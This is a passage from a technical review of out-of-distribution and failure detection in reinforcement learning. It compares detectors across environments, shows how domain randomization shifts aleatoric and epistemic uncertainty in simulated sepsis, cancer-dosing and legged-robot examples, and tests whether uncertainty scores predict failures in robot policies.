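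*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, a larger comparison by the same researchers, set the thresholds for PEDM and nearly all the other methods at the 95th percentile of normal scores. PEDM's average delay was then 12.5 steps, against 27.1 for ensemble disagreement and 38.9 for time-series features, the reverse of the earlier order.

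Some of the detections behind these delays are probably false alarms that happened to come after the onset. A threshold at the 95th percentile flags about 5% of normal steps, and a detector that raised alarms at random at that rate would take only about 20 steps to raise one. The average delay also covers only four anomalies, three of which are corrupted observations.

### What changes with more environments

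OOD-RL-Bench gives results for one agent in one environment with eight measurements per state. The larger comparison uses six environments, ten separately trained agents in each, and fifteen detectors. The order of the detectors changes from one environment to another:

| AUROC | LunarLander | Acrobot | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.885 | 0.904 | 0.981 |
| Time-series features | 0.913 | 0.698 | 0.974 |
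| Mahalanobis distance | 0.753 | 0.645 | 0.959 |
| Kernel density | 0.816 | 0.696 | 0.666 |

Kernel density beats Mahalanobis distance in LunarLander but does much worse in Humanoid, where the state has 45 measurements. This is consistent with kernel density's known difficulty with many dimensions, and it makes the LunarLander results a poor basis for choosing the method for a humanoid robot. Across all six environments, PEDM averaged 0.917, DEXTER 0.905, time-series features 0.898 and ensemble disagreement 0.864.

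These averages are higher than those in OOD-RL-Bench partly because they leave out hard cases. Only anomalies whose strength the researchers could control in every environment counted: random noise, dropped measurements, the sudden shift and the stuck actuator. Delayed observations and action-conditioned dynamics each failed this check in four of the six environments. The remaining results come from single environments, and those for dynamics scaling bear directly on the stuck pump:

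| AUROC under dynamics scaling | LunarLander | Acrobot | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.536 | 0.587 | 0.843 |
| PEDM | 0.790 | 0.948 | 0.727 |

Disagreement performed close to chance in LunarLander and Acrobot, as the pump example would suggest, but not in Breakout. Breakout's states are compressed screen images, and the experimenters applied the fault to the compressed form, which probably created inputs that no real screen would produce. Disagreement can detect these inputs because they are unfamiliar states.

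The researchers' own detector, ACTI, had the highest average AUROC, at 0.958. It compares a model that predicts the next state with one that predicts the previous state. But the researchers recommend a version with only the forward model, which had about the same AUROC and raised alarms slightly sooner. Two other design features helped more than the backward model did. Averaging the score over the last 20 steps raised AUROC by 0.040 but added about four steps of delay. Comparing each score with the normal level for that point in the episode raised AUROC by 0.009 and cut the delay by about 16 steps.

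The second of these depends on episodes following a similar course. A spacecraft always starts at the top and descends, but patients arrive on a ward at different stages of illness, so no single typical score for the fourth step would fit them all.

Nasvytis and colleagues reported that DEXTER+C needs fewer steps than other detectors to recognise an anomaly. In the larger comparison, DEXTER+C took 131.8 steps on average, against 46.4 for plain DEXTER. The studies use different anomalies and thresholds, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they show that accumulating evidence, as DEXTER+C does, doesn't guarantee an earlier alarm.

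### DEEDEE's claims on accuracy and compute

Aljaafari and colleagues claim that DEEDEE needs about 600 times less computation than earlier detectors and is about 5 percentage points more accurate on average. Their figures only partly support each claim.

The computation claim is based on training times. DEEDEE trained in 2.17 seconds, DEXTER in 20 minutes and PEDM in 4 minutes, so DEEDEE trained about 550 times as fast as DEXTER but only about 110 times as fast as PEDM. For a runtime alarm, the time to score a new state matters more. In the comparison by Mittag and colleagues, DEXTER took between 4 and 117 milliseconds per step, depending on the environment, and PEDM typically took about 0.2 milliseconds. A robot controller with a one-millisecond cycle could not run DEXTER at every step, so a faster version would be valuable. On a hospital ward with four-hour steps, all three methods are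 fast enough.

The accuracy claim depends on which tests one includes. The table averages the AUROC over the settings in each group:

| Type of anomaly | Settings | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated noise on observations | 12 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Correlated noise on the state itself | 12 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Changes to actions, body mass or outside forces | 20 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| All | 44 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

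The 5-point gain comes from the first group. Over all 44 settings the gain is 2.6 points, and in the last group DEEDEE is slightly worse. The table from Aljaafari and colleagues shows PEDM ahead of DEEDEE in one of the 12 tests with noisy observations, by 0.87 to 0.82, although they write that DEEDEE beat PEDM in all 12.

The difference is clearer under severe changes to Reacher, a simulated robot arm. In four of the five cases, PEDM scored between 0.95 and 0.99, while DEEDEE scored between 0.65 and 0.72. DEEDEE was ahead only for a change in body mass, at 0.72 against 0.56. DEEDEE uses only recent states, not actions, so it cannot directly detect when a familiar action has the wrong effect.

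The results for Pusher, another robot arm, raise a further doubt because DEEDEE and DEXTER both scored 0.84 or 0.85 on all five minor disturbances, about the same as on the severe ones. Aljaafari and colleagues took the strength of these disturbances from Haider and colleagues, who had found that the minor ones barely affected the agent and that no detector averaged more than 0.58 on them in Pusher. The detectors may therefore be responding to something other than the disturbance, such as the difference between early and late steps, and there was no matched-time control to rule this out. Mittag and colleagues found no such drift in DEXTER, but their six environments did not include Pusher, and they did not test DEEDEE. Until someone tests DEEDEE for it, DEEDEE is a promising detector of corrupted observations that needs little compute, but there is little reason to rely on it to detect a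 stuck pump.

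## What a simulator's variability does to each uncertainty

Agents that control robots or treat patients often train in a simulator, where mistakes harm nobody and data are easy to generate. But the simulator's designers must set quantities they do not know exactly, such as the friction under a robot's feet or the strength of a patient's response to a drug. Domain randomization randomly draws new values for these quantities in each training episode, so the agent trains on many slightly different robots or patients. The aim is a policy that works on the real robot or patient, whatever the true values are. The added variation also affects the agent's estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, each in a different way.

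### Variation within one patient and between patients

Suppose the return is the number of days, out of 28, that a sepsis patient spends without vasopressors. If one simulated patient went through the same illness many times under the same policy, the results would vary by chance around that patient's own average. Let this within-patient variance be 9. The averages also differ between patients because their parameters differ. Let this between-patient variance be 16, around an overall mean of 18 days. The law of total variance, applied here to patients instead of networks, gives

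$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\varphi\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid\varphi)\big]}_{\text{within one patient}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_\varphi\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid\varphi]\big)}_{\text{between patients}} = 9 + 16 = 25$$

where φ stands for the patient's parameters.

An agent that receives only the current state cannot identify which simulated patient it is treating. If it learns the full return distribution, it reports the entire variance of 25 as aleatoric, because more simulated episodes do not reduce it. An agent that learns only Q-values also averages over the patients. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) approximates the learned Q-value as the mean of the Q-values for all the parameters in the simulator.

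The figure of 25 describes the simulator's population, which may vary more than the real one. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, note that the original form of the method used broad uniform ranges that merely looked reasonable for each parameter. If real patients differ from each other with a variance of only 4, the correct figures are much lower:

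| Patient | Within | Between | Total variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulated patient | 9 | 16 | 25 | 5.0 days |
| Random real patient | 9 | 4 | 13 | 3.6 days |
| Real patient with known parameters | 9 | 0 | 9 | 3.0 days |

The agent reports the first row for everyone. To a clinician, the outcome would look far more random than it is, and an agent that penalises risk might reject a good treatment.

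Ensemble disagreement, by contrast, falls towards zero with unlimited simulated episodes, however varied the patients are, because every network learns the same mean and the same variance of 25. This suggests a rule that often fails in the studies discussed below, that a simulator's variability leads to overestimates of aleatoric uncertainty but does not affect epistemic uncertainty. None of the studies states the rule in that form.

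### Identifying the patient

A patient's parameters are already settled at admission, so each response to a dose gives some information about them. Suppose one response is as informative as a single reading of the patient's average return, with an error variance of 9. If the distributions are normal, a between-patient variance of *v*₀ shrinks after *n* responses to

$$v_n = \frac{1}{1/v_0 + n/9}$$

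The total variance for the next prediction is this remainder plus the 9 within the patient:

| Responses observed | Agent trained on the simulated spread (16) | Agent trained on the real spread (4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 13.0 |
| 1 | 14.8 | 11.8 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 10.4 |
| 9 | 9.9 | 9.8 |

After four responses, the two agents nearly agree, so a range that is too wide does little lasting harm if the agent can use the patient's history. Without memory, the first agent still reports 25 after nine responses.

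For an agent with memory, uncertainty from differences between patients counts as epistemic, because data on the patient's own responses would reduce it. But ensemble disagreement does not measure this uncertainty, since well-trained networks all predict the same wide distribution for a patient with no history. That suits an alarm, because a new patient from a familiar population calls for close observation rather than a fallback.

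Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, describe this situation as a latent Markov decision process (latent MDP). An MDP is the standard model of a decision problem in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of what comes next. In a latent MDP, each episode uses an MDP drawn at random from a set, and the agent is not told which. The best policy on average generally depends on the history, whereas in a single MDP the current state is enough.

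Suppose half the simulated patients respond only to drug A and half only to drug B. The right drug earns 1 point per step, an episode has 18 steps, and the state doesn't show the patient's type or past responses. Any policy without memory averages 9 points. A policy with memory can give drug A first and switch if the patient doesn't respond, so it scores 18 with patients who need drug A and 17 with those who need drug B. On average, it scores half a point less than a doctor who knows the patient's type, and this difference would stay the same in a longer episode.

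Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They bound the sim-to-real gap, which is the difference in real-world return between the policy trained in the simulator and the best possible policy. For an episode of *H* steps, the gap could be as large as *H*. If the set of simulators is finite and any two differ noticeably in at least one state and action, the bound grows only with a power of log *H*. Without that difference, it grows roughly with the square root of *H*. The guarantee weakens as the number of simulators increases. Fickinger and colleagues derive a tighter version, in which the bound for simulators that differ in this way grows with about the cube of their number.

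Two of the assumptions matter for a deployed agent. The real system must belong to the simulated set, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other in a bounded average time. The second assumption rules out irreversible mistakes. A robot arm in free space may satisfy it, but a hospital ward where patients can die does not. Chen and colleagues show that without this assumption the gap can grow in proportion to *H*, because an agent may do permanent damage before it learns which system it is in.

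In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme, Kumar and colleagues (2021) reach a similar model by studying agents that train under a limited number of conditions and then face new ones. Several environments may be compatible with the training experience, and the agent does not know which it will meet. Its problem is therefore partially observed, even if it observes every state completely. They call this problem the epistemic POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process). They approximate its solution with an ensemble, which improved results on Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels.

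The two models help explain why the same uncertainty can change from epistemic to aleatoric. Before training, a designer who does not know a robot's friction has epistemic uncertainty about it. If the designer draws the friction at random in every episode, that uncertainty becomes aleatoric from the agent's point of view. The epistemic POMDP covers the epistemic uncertainty that remains because the training conditions were limited.

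A drug-dosing study gives a rough idea of how much identifying the patient helps. In *Precision Dosing in Presence of Multiobjective Therapies by Integrating Reinforcement Learning*, De Carlo, Tosca and Magni (2025) simulated treatment with givinostat, a drug for polycythemia vera, a blood cancer that produces too many blood cells. The state consisted of categories for three blood counts and the last dose, so it included very little history. They trained one shared policy on 98 virtual patients and a separate policy for each of those patients, using that patient's own parameters. After eight months, the three counts were in their target ranges in 75% of patients under the shared policy, 93% under the individual policies and 79% under the clinical protocol.

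The 18-percentage-point difference is probably an optimistic estimate, because the individual agents had their patients' exact parameters from the first day. The safety results are harder to interpret because the two kinds of agent had different rewards. Severe side effects occurred in 44% of patients under the shared policy and in none under the individual ones, but De Carlo and colleagues had softened the penalty for severe side effects in the shared agent's reward, because with the original penalty it chose doses too low to work.

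### A hidden patient with prostate cancer

*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the hidden-patient model to prostate cancer. Continuous treatment with the drug abiraterone suppresses the sensitive cancer cells and leaves the resistant ones to grow without competition. In a small trial, doctors instead paused the drug when PSA, a blood marker of the amount of tumour, fell below half its starting value, and resumed it when PSA returned to its starting value. This rule, AT50, uses the same thresholds for every patient and responds only to the latest reading.

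The learned policy decides each month whether to give the drug, based on all past readings and decisions. The hidden parameters describe the initial mix of sensitive and resistant cells, how strongly they compete and how fast they grow. In a simulation of about five years, the cancer took an average of 29.6 months to progress under AT50 and 50.4 months under the learned policy. Both policies gave the drug in a similar share of months.

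Xie and colleagues also trained policies on a broad synthetic population that was not modelled on the patients of interest, then applied them to 32 tumour compositions that earlier researchers had fitted to clinical records. These policies did about as well as policies trained on a population calibrated to the same 32 patients. This agrees with the calculation above, in which an excessively wide range matters little once the agent has a history. But the 32 patients follow the same equations as the synthetic ones, so the test covers a wrong distribution of patients, not a wrong model of the disease.

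To handle errors in the model itself, they trained the policy against an opponent that can shift the patient's parameters away from the assumed population. The resulting policy performed nearly as well as the ordinary one in the original model and much better under shifted dynamics. This robust training reduces the harm from a wrong simulator but doesn't detect the error, so an alarm would still be useful.

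### When the simulator leaves out noise

A simulator can vary a lot between episodes but very little within one. Desai, Karnan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Stochastic Grounded Action Transformation for Robot Learning in Simulation* that domain randomization draws its parameters before the episode starts, after which the simulated physics may be fully deterministic. In the sepsis example, such a simulator would include the between-patient variance of 16 but not the within-patient variance of 9.

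An agent without memory would then report a variance of 16. This is close to the correct 13 for a random real patient, so a check on the whole population might find little wrong. But an agent with memory would soon identify the simulated patient and report a variance near 0, when the correct figure is 9. So the same simulator can overstate aleatoric uncertainty at admission and understate it a day later.

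The givinostat simulator has this gap because De Carlo and colleagues left out residual variability, which is whatever the drug model does not explain, including measurement error. The same virtual patient on the same doses therefore always has the same blood counts. They call the omission "a significant simplification" and expect reinforcement learning to be less effective when the variability is present. They did not estimate uncertainty, but an accurate return distribution for one of the individual agents would have had no spread.

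Desai and colleagues measured how leaving noise out of a simulator can affect a real robot. They put foam under artificial turf and had a small humanoid robot, the NAO, learn to walk on the uneven surface. They compared two methods that use recordings from the real robot to correct the simulator. The first predicts only the most likely next state, while the second draws the next state from a predicted distribution, which brings the randomness of the ground into the simulator. After two rounds of correction, the robot fell in all ten trials with the first method and in one of ten with the second, at almost the same speed (18.5 and 18.0 cm per second). The policy trained without noise leaned forward to walk faster, which worked only as long as every step went as predicted.

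The prostate-cancer simulation has a similar weakness, since the tumour develops deterministically once the patient's parameters and treatment are given. Xie and colleagues therefore added random errors of up to about 20% to the PSA readings. AT50 was then only slightly better than continuous treatment. For example, if PSA is really at 60% of its starting value, a reading that is 20% too low puts it at 48%, and the doctor stops the drug too early. The learned policy also lost much of its benefit, unless it had trained with such errors, in which case it did nearly as well as with exact readings.

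### When simulated patients are few

The other half of the rule, that variability does not affect epistemic uncertainty, depends on plentiful data. Suppose each network in an ensemble estimates the average return from its own 100 simulated episodes. If every episode has a different patient, the variance between the networks' estimates is 25/100, or 0.25. If all the episodes come from one patient, it is 9/100, or 0.09. A more varied simulator also raises ensemble disagreement, because noisier targets are harder to learn from. With 10,000 episodes per network, the variances fall to 0.0025 and 0.0009, and the difference no longer matters in practice.

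The number of patients may matter more than the number of episodes. If each network trains on 100 episodes from ten patients of its own, its estimate has a variance of 16/10 + 9/100, or 1.69. A million episodes with the same ten patients would only reduce the variance to about 1.6. If all the networks share those ten patients, adding episodes moves their disagreement towards zero but does not remove the error they have in common. A designer who wants disagreement to reflect a shortage of patients should therefore give each network a different sample of patients, not just different episodes. The same applies to any simulator with a fixed set of virtual patients, such as the 98 in the givinostat study.

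Xie and colleagues derive a bound on how much a policy loses because it trained on a finite number of simulated patients. Their model has four parameters per patient. If the return changes smoothly with these parameters, the bound shrinks roughly as the inverse fourth root of the number of simulated patients, so halving it takes about 16 times as many. The bound holds only if the simulated population includes the patients who will receive the treatment.

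Real records are always limited, so the two uncertainties are likely to mix in them too. In Nanayakkara's work on sepsis, *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning*, the agent's uncertainty about its own predictions rose as patients deteriorated. According to the paper, this happened because such states are uncommon in the training data and because the underlying causes of deterioration vary widely between patients. The first reason is a lack of data. The second is variation between patients, which appears in the epistemic estimate because there are too few records of each cause to average it out.

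### When the simulator leaves out a condition

Suppose the simulator omits a condition that lengthens vasopressor treatment by six days. Patients with this condition have a true mean of 12 days without vasopressors, but the agent predicts 18. Under the formal definition in the second section, the epistemic uncertainty is the squared error of the predicted mean, which is 36. If these patients otherwise vary as much as other real patients, the expected squared error is 13 + 36, or 49.

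With unlimited simulated data, the agent's aleatoric uncertainty is 25 and its epistemic uncertainty is almost 0. The simulator's excess variability therefore does not compensate for the missing condition, and it causes the uncertainty to be labeled aleatoric rather than epistemic. An alarm based on epistemic uncertainty would not go off unless the condition also made the patient's measurements look unfamiliar. More simulation makes this worse because it removes the disagreement that a smaller dataset might have left. Festor and colleagues found low epistemic uncertainty in the states their sepsis agent visited most, but a designer can simulate as many visits as desired without learning anything about real patients.

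Simulating a wider range of patients might include someone who resembles the missing group, which would lower the true epistemic error, but it can also make a fault harder to detect. In the previous section, a detector that compares predicted and observed blood pressure noticed a stuck pump when the predictions had a standard deviation of 2 mmHg, but would have missed it at 4 mmHg. Suppose the standard deviation is 2 mmHg within one patient, and simulated patients' responses to a vasopressor differ with a standard deviation of 3.5 mmHg. For a model without memory, the total standard deviation is √(4 + 12.25), or about 4 mmHg, so a patient whose pump has stuck looks like a simulated patient who responds weakly to the drug. A model with memory could still detect the fault if the patient had responded normally until then.

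### A learned simulator without falls

Some simulators are neural networks trained on recordings, and their gaps depend on what the recordings contain. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, examined the Robotic World Model, a published simulator of this type for the four-legged robot ANYmal D. The model predicts the robot's next state from recent states and joint commands, and a policy trains on the predicted movements. The released recording has 10,000 rows, or 200 seconds of trotting on flat ground, and the robot never falls.

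Singh trained new simulators on this recording and trained policies inside them. The policies from three single-network simulators earned imagined returns of 3.8 to 5.1, compared with 2.1 for a policy trained in the released simulator. At most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes ended in a fall. When Singh ran the same policies in a separate physics model, they fell in all 80 episodes. Their imagined states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of the original researchers' policy. The policies had learned movements that the simulators wrongly rated as successful, and the recording contained no data that could have corrected the error.

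An extension of the simulator has five output heads and subtracts their disagreement from the reward to keep the policy near familiar states. Singh tested how well this disagreement reflects the actual error in the released version. After 100 predicted steps, the rank correlation between the two was 0.90, partly because both grow with time, as in the matched-time comparisons of the previous section. With the episode and number of steps held fixed, the correlation was still 0.42.

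The disagreement greatly underestimated the error. If it were a correct standard deviation, 68% of the errors should have been smaller than it, but only 4.6% were. To reach 68%, Singh would have had to multiply it by 6.6 after one step and by 31 after 100. One reason is that the members share 89% of their parameters. Another is that every member receives the average prediction as its next input, which keeps their predictions from drifting apart.

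Each head also predicts a variance of its own, meant to capture randomness in the robot's movement. This aleatoric estimate collapses because of the way the network trains. The loss draws a random sample from the predicted distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and squares its distance from the observed value *y*. For standard normal noise ε, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu+\sigma\varepsilon-y)^2\big] = (\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2$$

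which is always smallest at σ = 0. If this loss trained the sepsis agent, the within-patient variance of 9 would disappear from its predictions even though it was present in the data. One step ahead, the predicted standard deviation in the released simulator was 1,827 times smaller than the error. The developers had read the small value as a sign that the robot has little noise. So in this system both estimates were too low, and for different reasons.

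Singh also tested several signals as alarms during imagined episodes, to flag the step at which a prediction became worse than assuming no change. A simple step counter had an AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.54 for a check on whether the joint angles matched the joint speeds and 0.50 for a measure of how fast small errors grow. Ensemble disagreement was no better than a fixed schedule for deciding when to replace a prediction with the robot's true state.

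More varied data did not solve the problem, but the test was flawed. Singh generated 6 million steps in the physics model, varying the physics in half of the episodes, and trained new simulators on them. Policies from these simulators didn't walk either. Singh attributes this partly to mistakes in scaling the data and to training on only about a tenth of it, so the result is not evidence against variability. One researcher did the audit, using a home-built physics model and no tests on a real robot. However, its main finding about falls does not depend on precise measurement, because the difference between 0.2% and 100% is so large.

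### Checking the simulator against real data

A designer can use recordings from the real system to correct the width of the simulated range. In offline domain randomization, the designer fits the distribution of the simulator's parameters to real transitions, then trains the policy on draws from that distribution. Fickinger and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the fitted distribution concentrates on the true parameters and its spread shrinks to zero.

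Their proof concerns one real system, such as a particular robot, for which zero spread is correct and only the variation within episodes should remain. Records from a ward come from many patients, so the fitted spread should approach the real between-patient variance, which is 4 in the example. The proof also assumes that the true parameters lie within the simulator's range. If the simulator lacks a condition, the fit can at best find the closest substitute, and a large dataset may make that substitute look certain.

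Danesh and colleagues use real recordings to decide whether the range is wide enough. Their method, uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning (UARL), trains an ensemble of Q-networks on a narrow range of simulated conditions. It also collects data from a somewhat wider range, and there it penalises each network for agreeing with its own one-step target:

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(Q_i-y_i)^2}{2\delta^2}\Big)$$

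Here *y*ᵢ is the target for network *i*, and δ is 0.01. The penalty is 1 if the network matches its target, 0.61 if it is off by 0.01 and about 0.01 if it is off by 0.03. This should make the networks disagree just outside the range they have trained on, where an ordinary ensemble might agree by accident. The designer then computes the networks' disagreement on recordings from the real system. If the disagreement is above a threshold, the designer adds the wider range to the training data, puts a still wider one in its place, and repeats the check.

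They tested this on a real ANYmal D, the same type of robot as in Singh's audit. They first made ten recordings of the robot using a safe default policy. With the simulated robot's body mass varied by up to 1 kg in either direction, the disagreement on these recordings was too high, and the method rejected the new policy. It approved the policy after further training with changes of up to 3 kg. The simulator's default range was 5 kg in either direction, so the method also avoided some unnecessary variability. The approved policy then walked for 60 seconds on each of three surfaces without failing, both with and without a 3 kg load.

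The trial shows that the approved policy worked, but not that the rejected one would have failed. Danesh and colleagues provide better evidence for the check using a simulated four-legged robot, where they ran the policies whether or not the check approved them. As the training range widened, disagreement on the target data fell and the return rose.

Their theoretical argument is weaker. They prove that changing the dynamics changes the correct Q-values, and infer that the ensemble's variance will reliably detect the change. But a change in the correct values does not make the networks disagree. The added penalty doesn't guarantee disagreement either, since two networks could both miss their targets by the same amount in the same direction.

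The method varies one parameter at a time and, as Danesh and colleagues acknowledge, depends on representative recordings from the real system. Ten recordings may be enough for a robot in a fixed setting, but they would miss a good deal on a hospital ward. If one patient in ten has a condition that the simulator omits, there is a 35% chance that ten randomly chosen patient records will contain no case of it, in which case the check could not detect the omission.

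## Whether failures gather where epistemic uncertainty is high

Most tests in the earlier sections measured how well a score separates unfamiliar or altered situations from normal ones. Operators care more about failures, such as a wrong dose that kills a patient or a robot that drops what it is carrying. An alarm based on epistemic uncertainty can prevent many failures only if they happen mainly where that uncertainty is high. An agent should make more mistakes where it has learned less, but it can also act correctly in an unfamiliar state or fail in a familiar one, so whether failures gather where uncertainty is high has to be tested separately.

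### How to test the claim

Failure has to be defined first, because the results depend on the definition. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained agents to give insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. They counted a run as a catastrophic failure if blood glucose fell below 5 mg/dL. One version of the agent failed in 20 of 9,000 ten-day runs, but in only 5 when the runs lasted three days.

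The score must also come from before the failure. A robot that has dropped a cup sees an unusual scene, so a score that rises after the drop has detected the failure without predicting it. Episode length can also distort the comparison. Some tests use the highest score from any step as the score for the whole episode, and failed attempts often run until a time limit while successful ones end early. If every step has a 2% chance of a high score regardless of outcome, a 20-step success gets at least one high score 33% of the time, and a 35-step failure 51% of the time. Comparing scores at the same step of each episode avoids this.

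The tester then sorts the episodes by score and compares failure rates. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 episodes, 60 of which fail, and the alarm flags the 500 episodes with the highest scores:

| Scores | Episodes | Failures | Failure rate | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest 5% (flagged) | 500 | 40 | 8% | 67% |
| Next 15% | 1,500 | 8 | 0.5% | 13% |
| Lowest 80% | 8,000 | 12 | 0.15% | 20% |

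Two thirds of the failures lie in 5% of the episodes, and a flagged episode is 38 times as likely to fail as an unflagged one. Yet 460 of the 500 alarms, or 92%, precede no failure. The share of failures that the alarm flags is a measure of concentration. The share of alarms that precede a failure is the alarm's precision, which also depends on how common failures are:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{share of failures flagged} \times \text{failure rate}}{\text{share of episodes flagged}} = \frac{0.667 \times 0.006}{0.05} = 0.08$$

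If 600 episodes failed instead of 60 and the alarm still flagged two thirds of them, 400 of the 500 alarms would precede a failure, and precision would be 80%. With only 60 failures, flagging 500 episodes would produce 440 false alarms even with a perfect uncertainty score. Failures can therefore gather where uncertainty is high even when precision is low, and the alarm may still produce more false alarms than staff will tolerate.

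Because failures are rare, the test also requires many runs. With 60 failures, the 95% confidence interval for the flagged share runs from about 54% to 77%. Fox and colleagues saw no failures in their first five test seeds, which comprise 450 runs and more than 12 years of simulated treatment. At the failure rate in the full test, those runs would produce one failure on average, and the chance of seeing none is 37%. Collecting 60 failures at that rate would take about 27,000 runs.

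### Perturbing the weights of a robot policy

Two 2026 studies compare uncertainty with failure in vision-language-action (VLA) models, which are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup in the box", and output movements. The policies in both studies learned by imitating demonstrations, so they have no Q-values. Their uncertainty scores depend instead on the actions or on the network's internal representation of the input.

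Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, imitate an ensemble without training additional networks. Their method, perturbation-based failure detection (PFD), makes random changes to the weights of a finished policy. For a weight matrix *W*₀ with *d* inputs, variant *k* uses

$$W^{(k)} = W_0 + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{d}}\,A^{(k)}\big(B^{(k)}\big)^{\mathsf T}$$

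where *A* and *B* contain random numbers and σ sets the size of the change. Both matrices have only 64 columns, which saves memory. For a 2,048 × 2,048 weight matrix, they hold about 262,000 numbers, compared with 4.2 million for a full matrix of changes.

The original policy and four variants with slightly different weights predict the next movements from the same observation. The robot carries out the original policy's movements. The uncertainty is the variance of the five predictions, averaged over the last five scores. The reasoning is that small changes to the weights should hardly alter a movement that the training data determine well.

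Lee and Har tested a policy called π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, a simulated set of household tasks that moves the objects, changes their appearance or changes the surroundings. They ran 500 attempts in each of 12 suites of tasks, or 6,000 in total. They also trained a real robot arm to put a green cup in a box and tested it with a black cup. The AUROC in the table compares failed attempts with successful ones:

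| Score | What it measures | Simulation, mean AUROC | Real robot, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-KMeans | Distance from the representations in successful runs | 0.625 | 0.822 |
| Random network distillation | Error in copying a random network | 0.736 | 0.948 |
| Action sampling | Variance of actions sampled from one policy | 0.814 | 0.803 |
| Action entropy (ACE) | Entropy of the positions in sampled actions | 0.843 | 0.716 |
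| PFD | Disagreement between perturbed policies | 0.866 | 0.862 |

Failed attempts therefore tended to have higher uncertainty. But the simulation gives only weak evidence that epistemic uncertainty in particular is responsible. Action entropy comes from a single policy and mainly reflects how varied the policy's likely movements are, which is closer to aleatoric uncertainty. Yet action entropy was nearly as good as PFD on average and better in six of the 12 suites. PFD beat action sampling, its closest counterpart, in all 12, though.

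The real-robot test had only 50 attempts, 20 of them failures, and random network distillation did best. Lee and Har suggest that novelty may be more closely tied to failure in a single, tightly constrained task. They chose PFD's σ for this test using 30 other runs, including ten failures. In those runs, AUROC was 0.75 with σ at 0.1 but only 0.40 with σ at 0.3, while the best σ in simulation had been 0.6. PFD needs no training, but tuning it requires recorded failures, and a poor setting can make it worse than guessing.

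Episode length may have raised the AUROC of all five scores. Each attempt's score was the highest from any of its steps, and attempts with the real arm usually failed because the arm had not finished within 35 planning steps, so failed attempts tended to have more steps in which to reach a high score. The step counter in Singh's audit of the ANYmal simulator showed that time alone can be informative.

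Two of the simulated suites show how far concentration and precision can diverge. Lee and Har report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures that the alarm catches and the share of successes that it leaves alone. If we assume that these two shares were equal, PFD's precision follows:

| Suite | Failures in 500 attempts | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | Estimated precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
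| Spatial tasks, altered objects | 11 | 0.947 | 0.905 | 18% |
| Object tasks, moved objects | 395 | 0.640 | 0.613 | 86% |

PFD recognised failures far better on the spatial tasks than on the object tasks, though most of its alarms on the spatial tasks were false. It did poorly on the object tasks, where random alarms would have had a precision of 79%.

### Missing demonstrations and harmless noise

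*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) measures missing data more directly. It applies the Gaussian-process variance from the section on estimators, which grows with distance from the training data, to the internal representations of an already trained policy, SmolVLA. The KV-CTX version uses the processed images, instruction and robot position, and the KV-DEC version uses the part of the network that generates movements. The main comparison method, VFD, measures disagreement between two separately trained policies. Scoring 500 starting situations took 0.8 minutes of GPU time with KV-CTX and 38.8 minutes with VFD.

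In the first experiment, the policies had demonstrations for three of ten household tasks. They succeeded in 70 to 88% of attempts at those three and almost always failed at the other seven. This is strong evidence that failures gather where data are missing, at least when a whole task has no demonstrations.

Policies tended to fail more often on tasks with higher uncertainty scores, but a plain count of each task's demonstrations correlated with failure slightly more strongly. Averaged over policies before and after they received more demonstrations, the rank correlation between a task's uncertainty and its failure rate was 0.77 for KV-CTX and 0.75 for both KV-DEC and VFD. For the demonstration count, it was 0.82. A count doesn't help with a task or scene that nobody has labelled, so the uncertainty scores are still useful after deployment.

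The scores predicted failure much less well within a single task. After the policies had received demonstrations for more tasks, the AUROC for failure was 0.61 for KV-DEC, 0.57 for KV-CTX and 0.55 for VFD. Keller and colleagues ran each policy three times from the same starting situations and divided the variance in success into three parts. Differences between tasks accounted for 27 to 37%, reproducible differences between starting situations for 20 to 25%, and differences between repeated attempts from the same start for about 44%. The scores were weak partly because of this last, chance variation, since no score computed from the starting observation can predict which repeated attempts will fail.

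To create larger differences within tasks, they trained new policies on all ten tasks and then altered the inputs. For each type of alteration, they measured how well a score separated altered from normal starting observations, and how much success the policy lost. The rank correlation between the two was 0.75 to 0.79 for KV-DEC, KV-CTX and VFD. The table gives four alterations, along with the unaltered case:

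| Alteration | KV-DEC's AUROC for detecting it | Policy's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 79% |
| Mild noise on both camera images | 0.59 | No observed loss |
| Object names replaced by synonyms | 0.99 | 27% |
| Instruction strongly paraphrased | 1.00 | 13% |
| Wrist camera blacked out | 1.00 | 0% |

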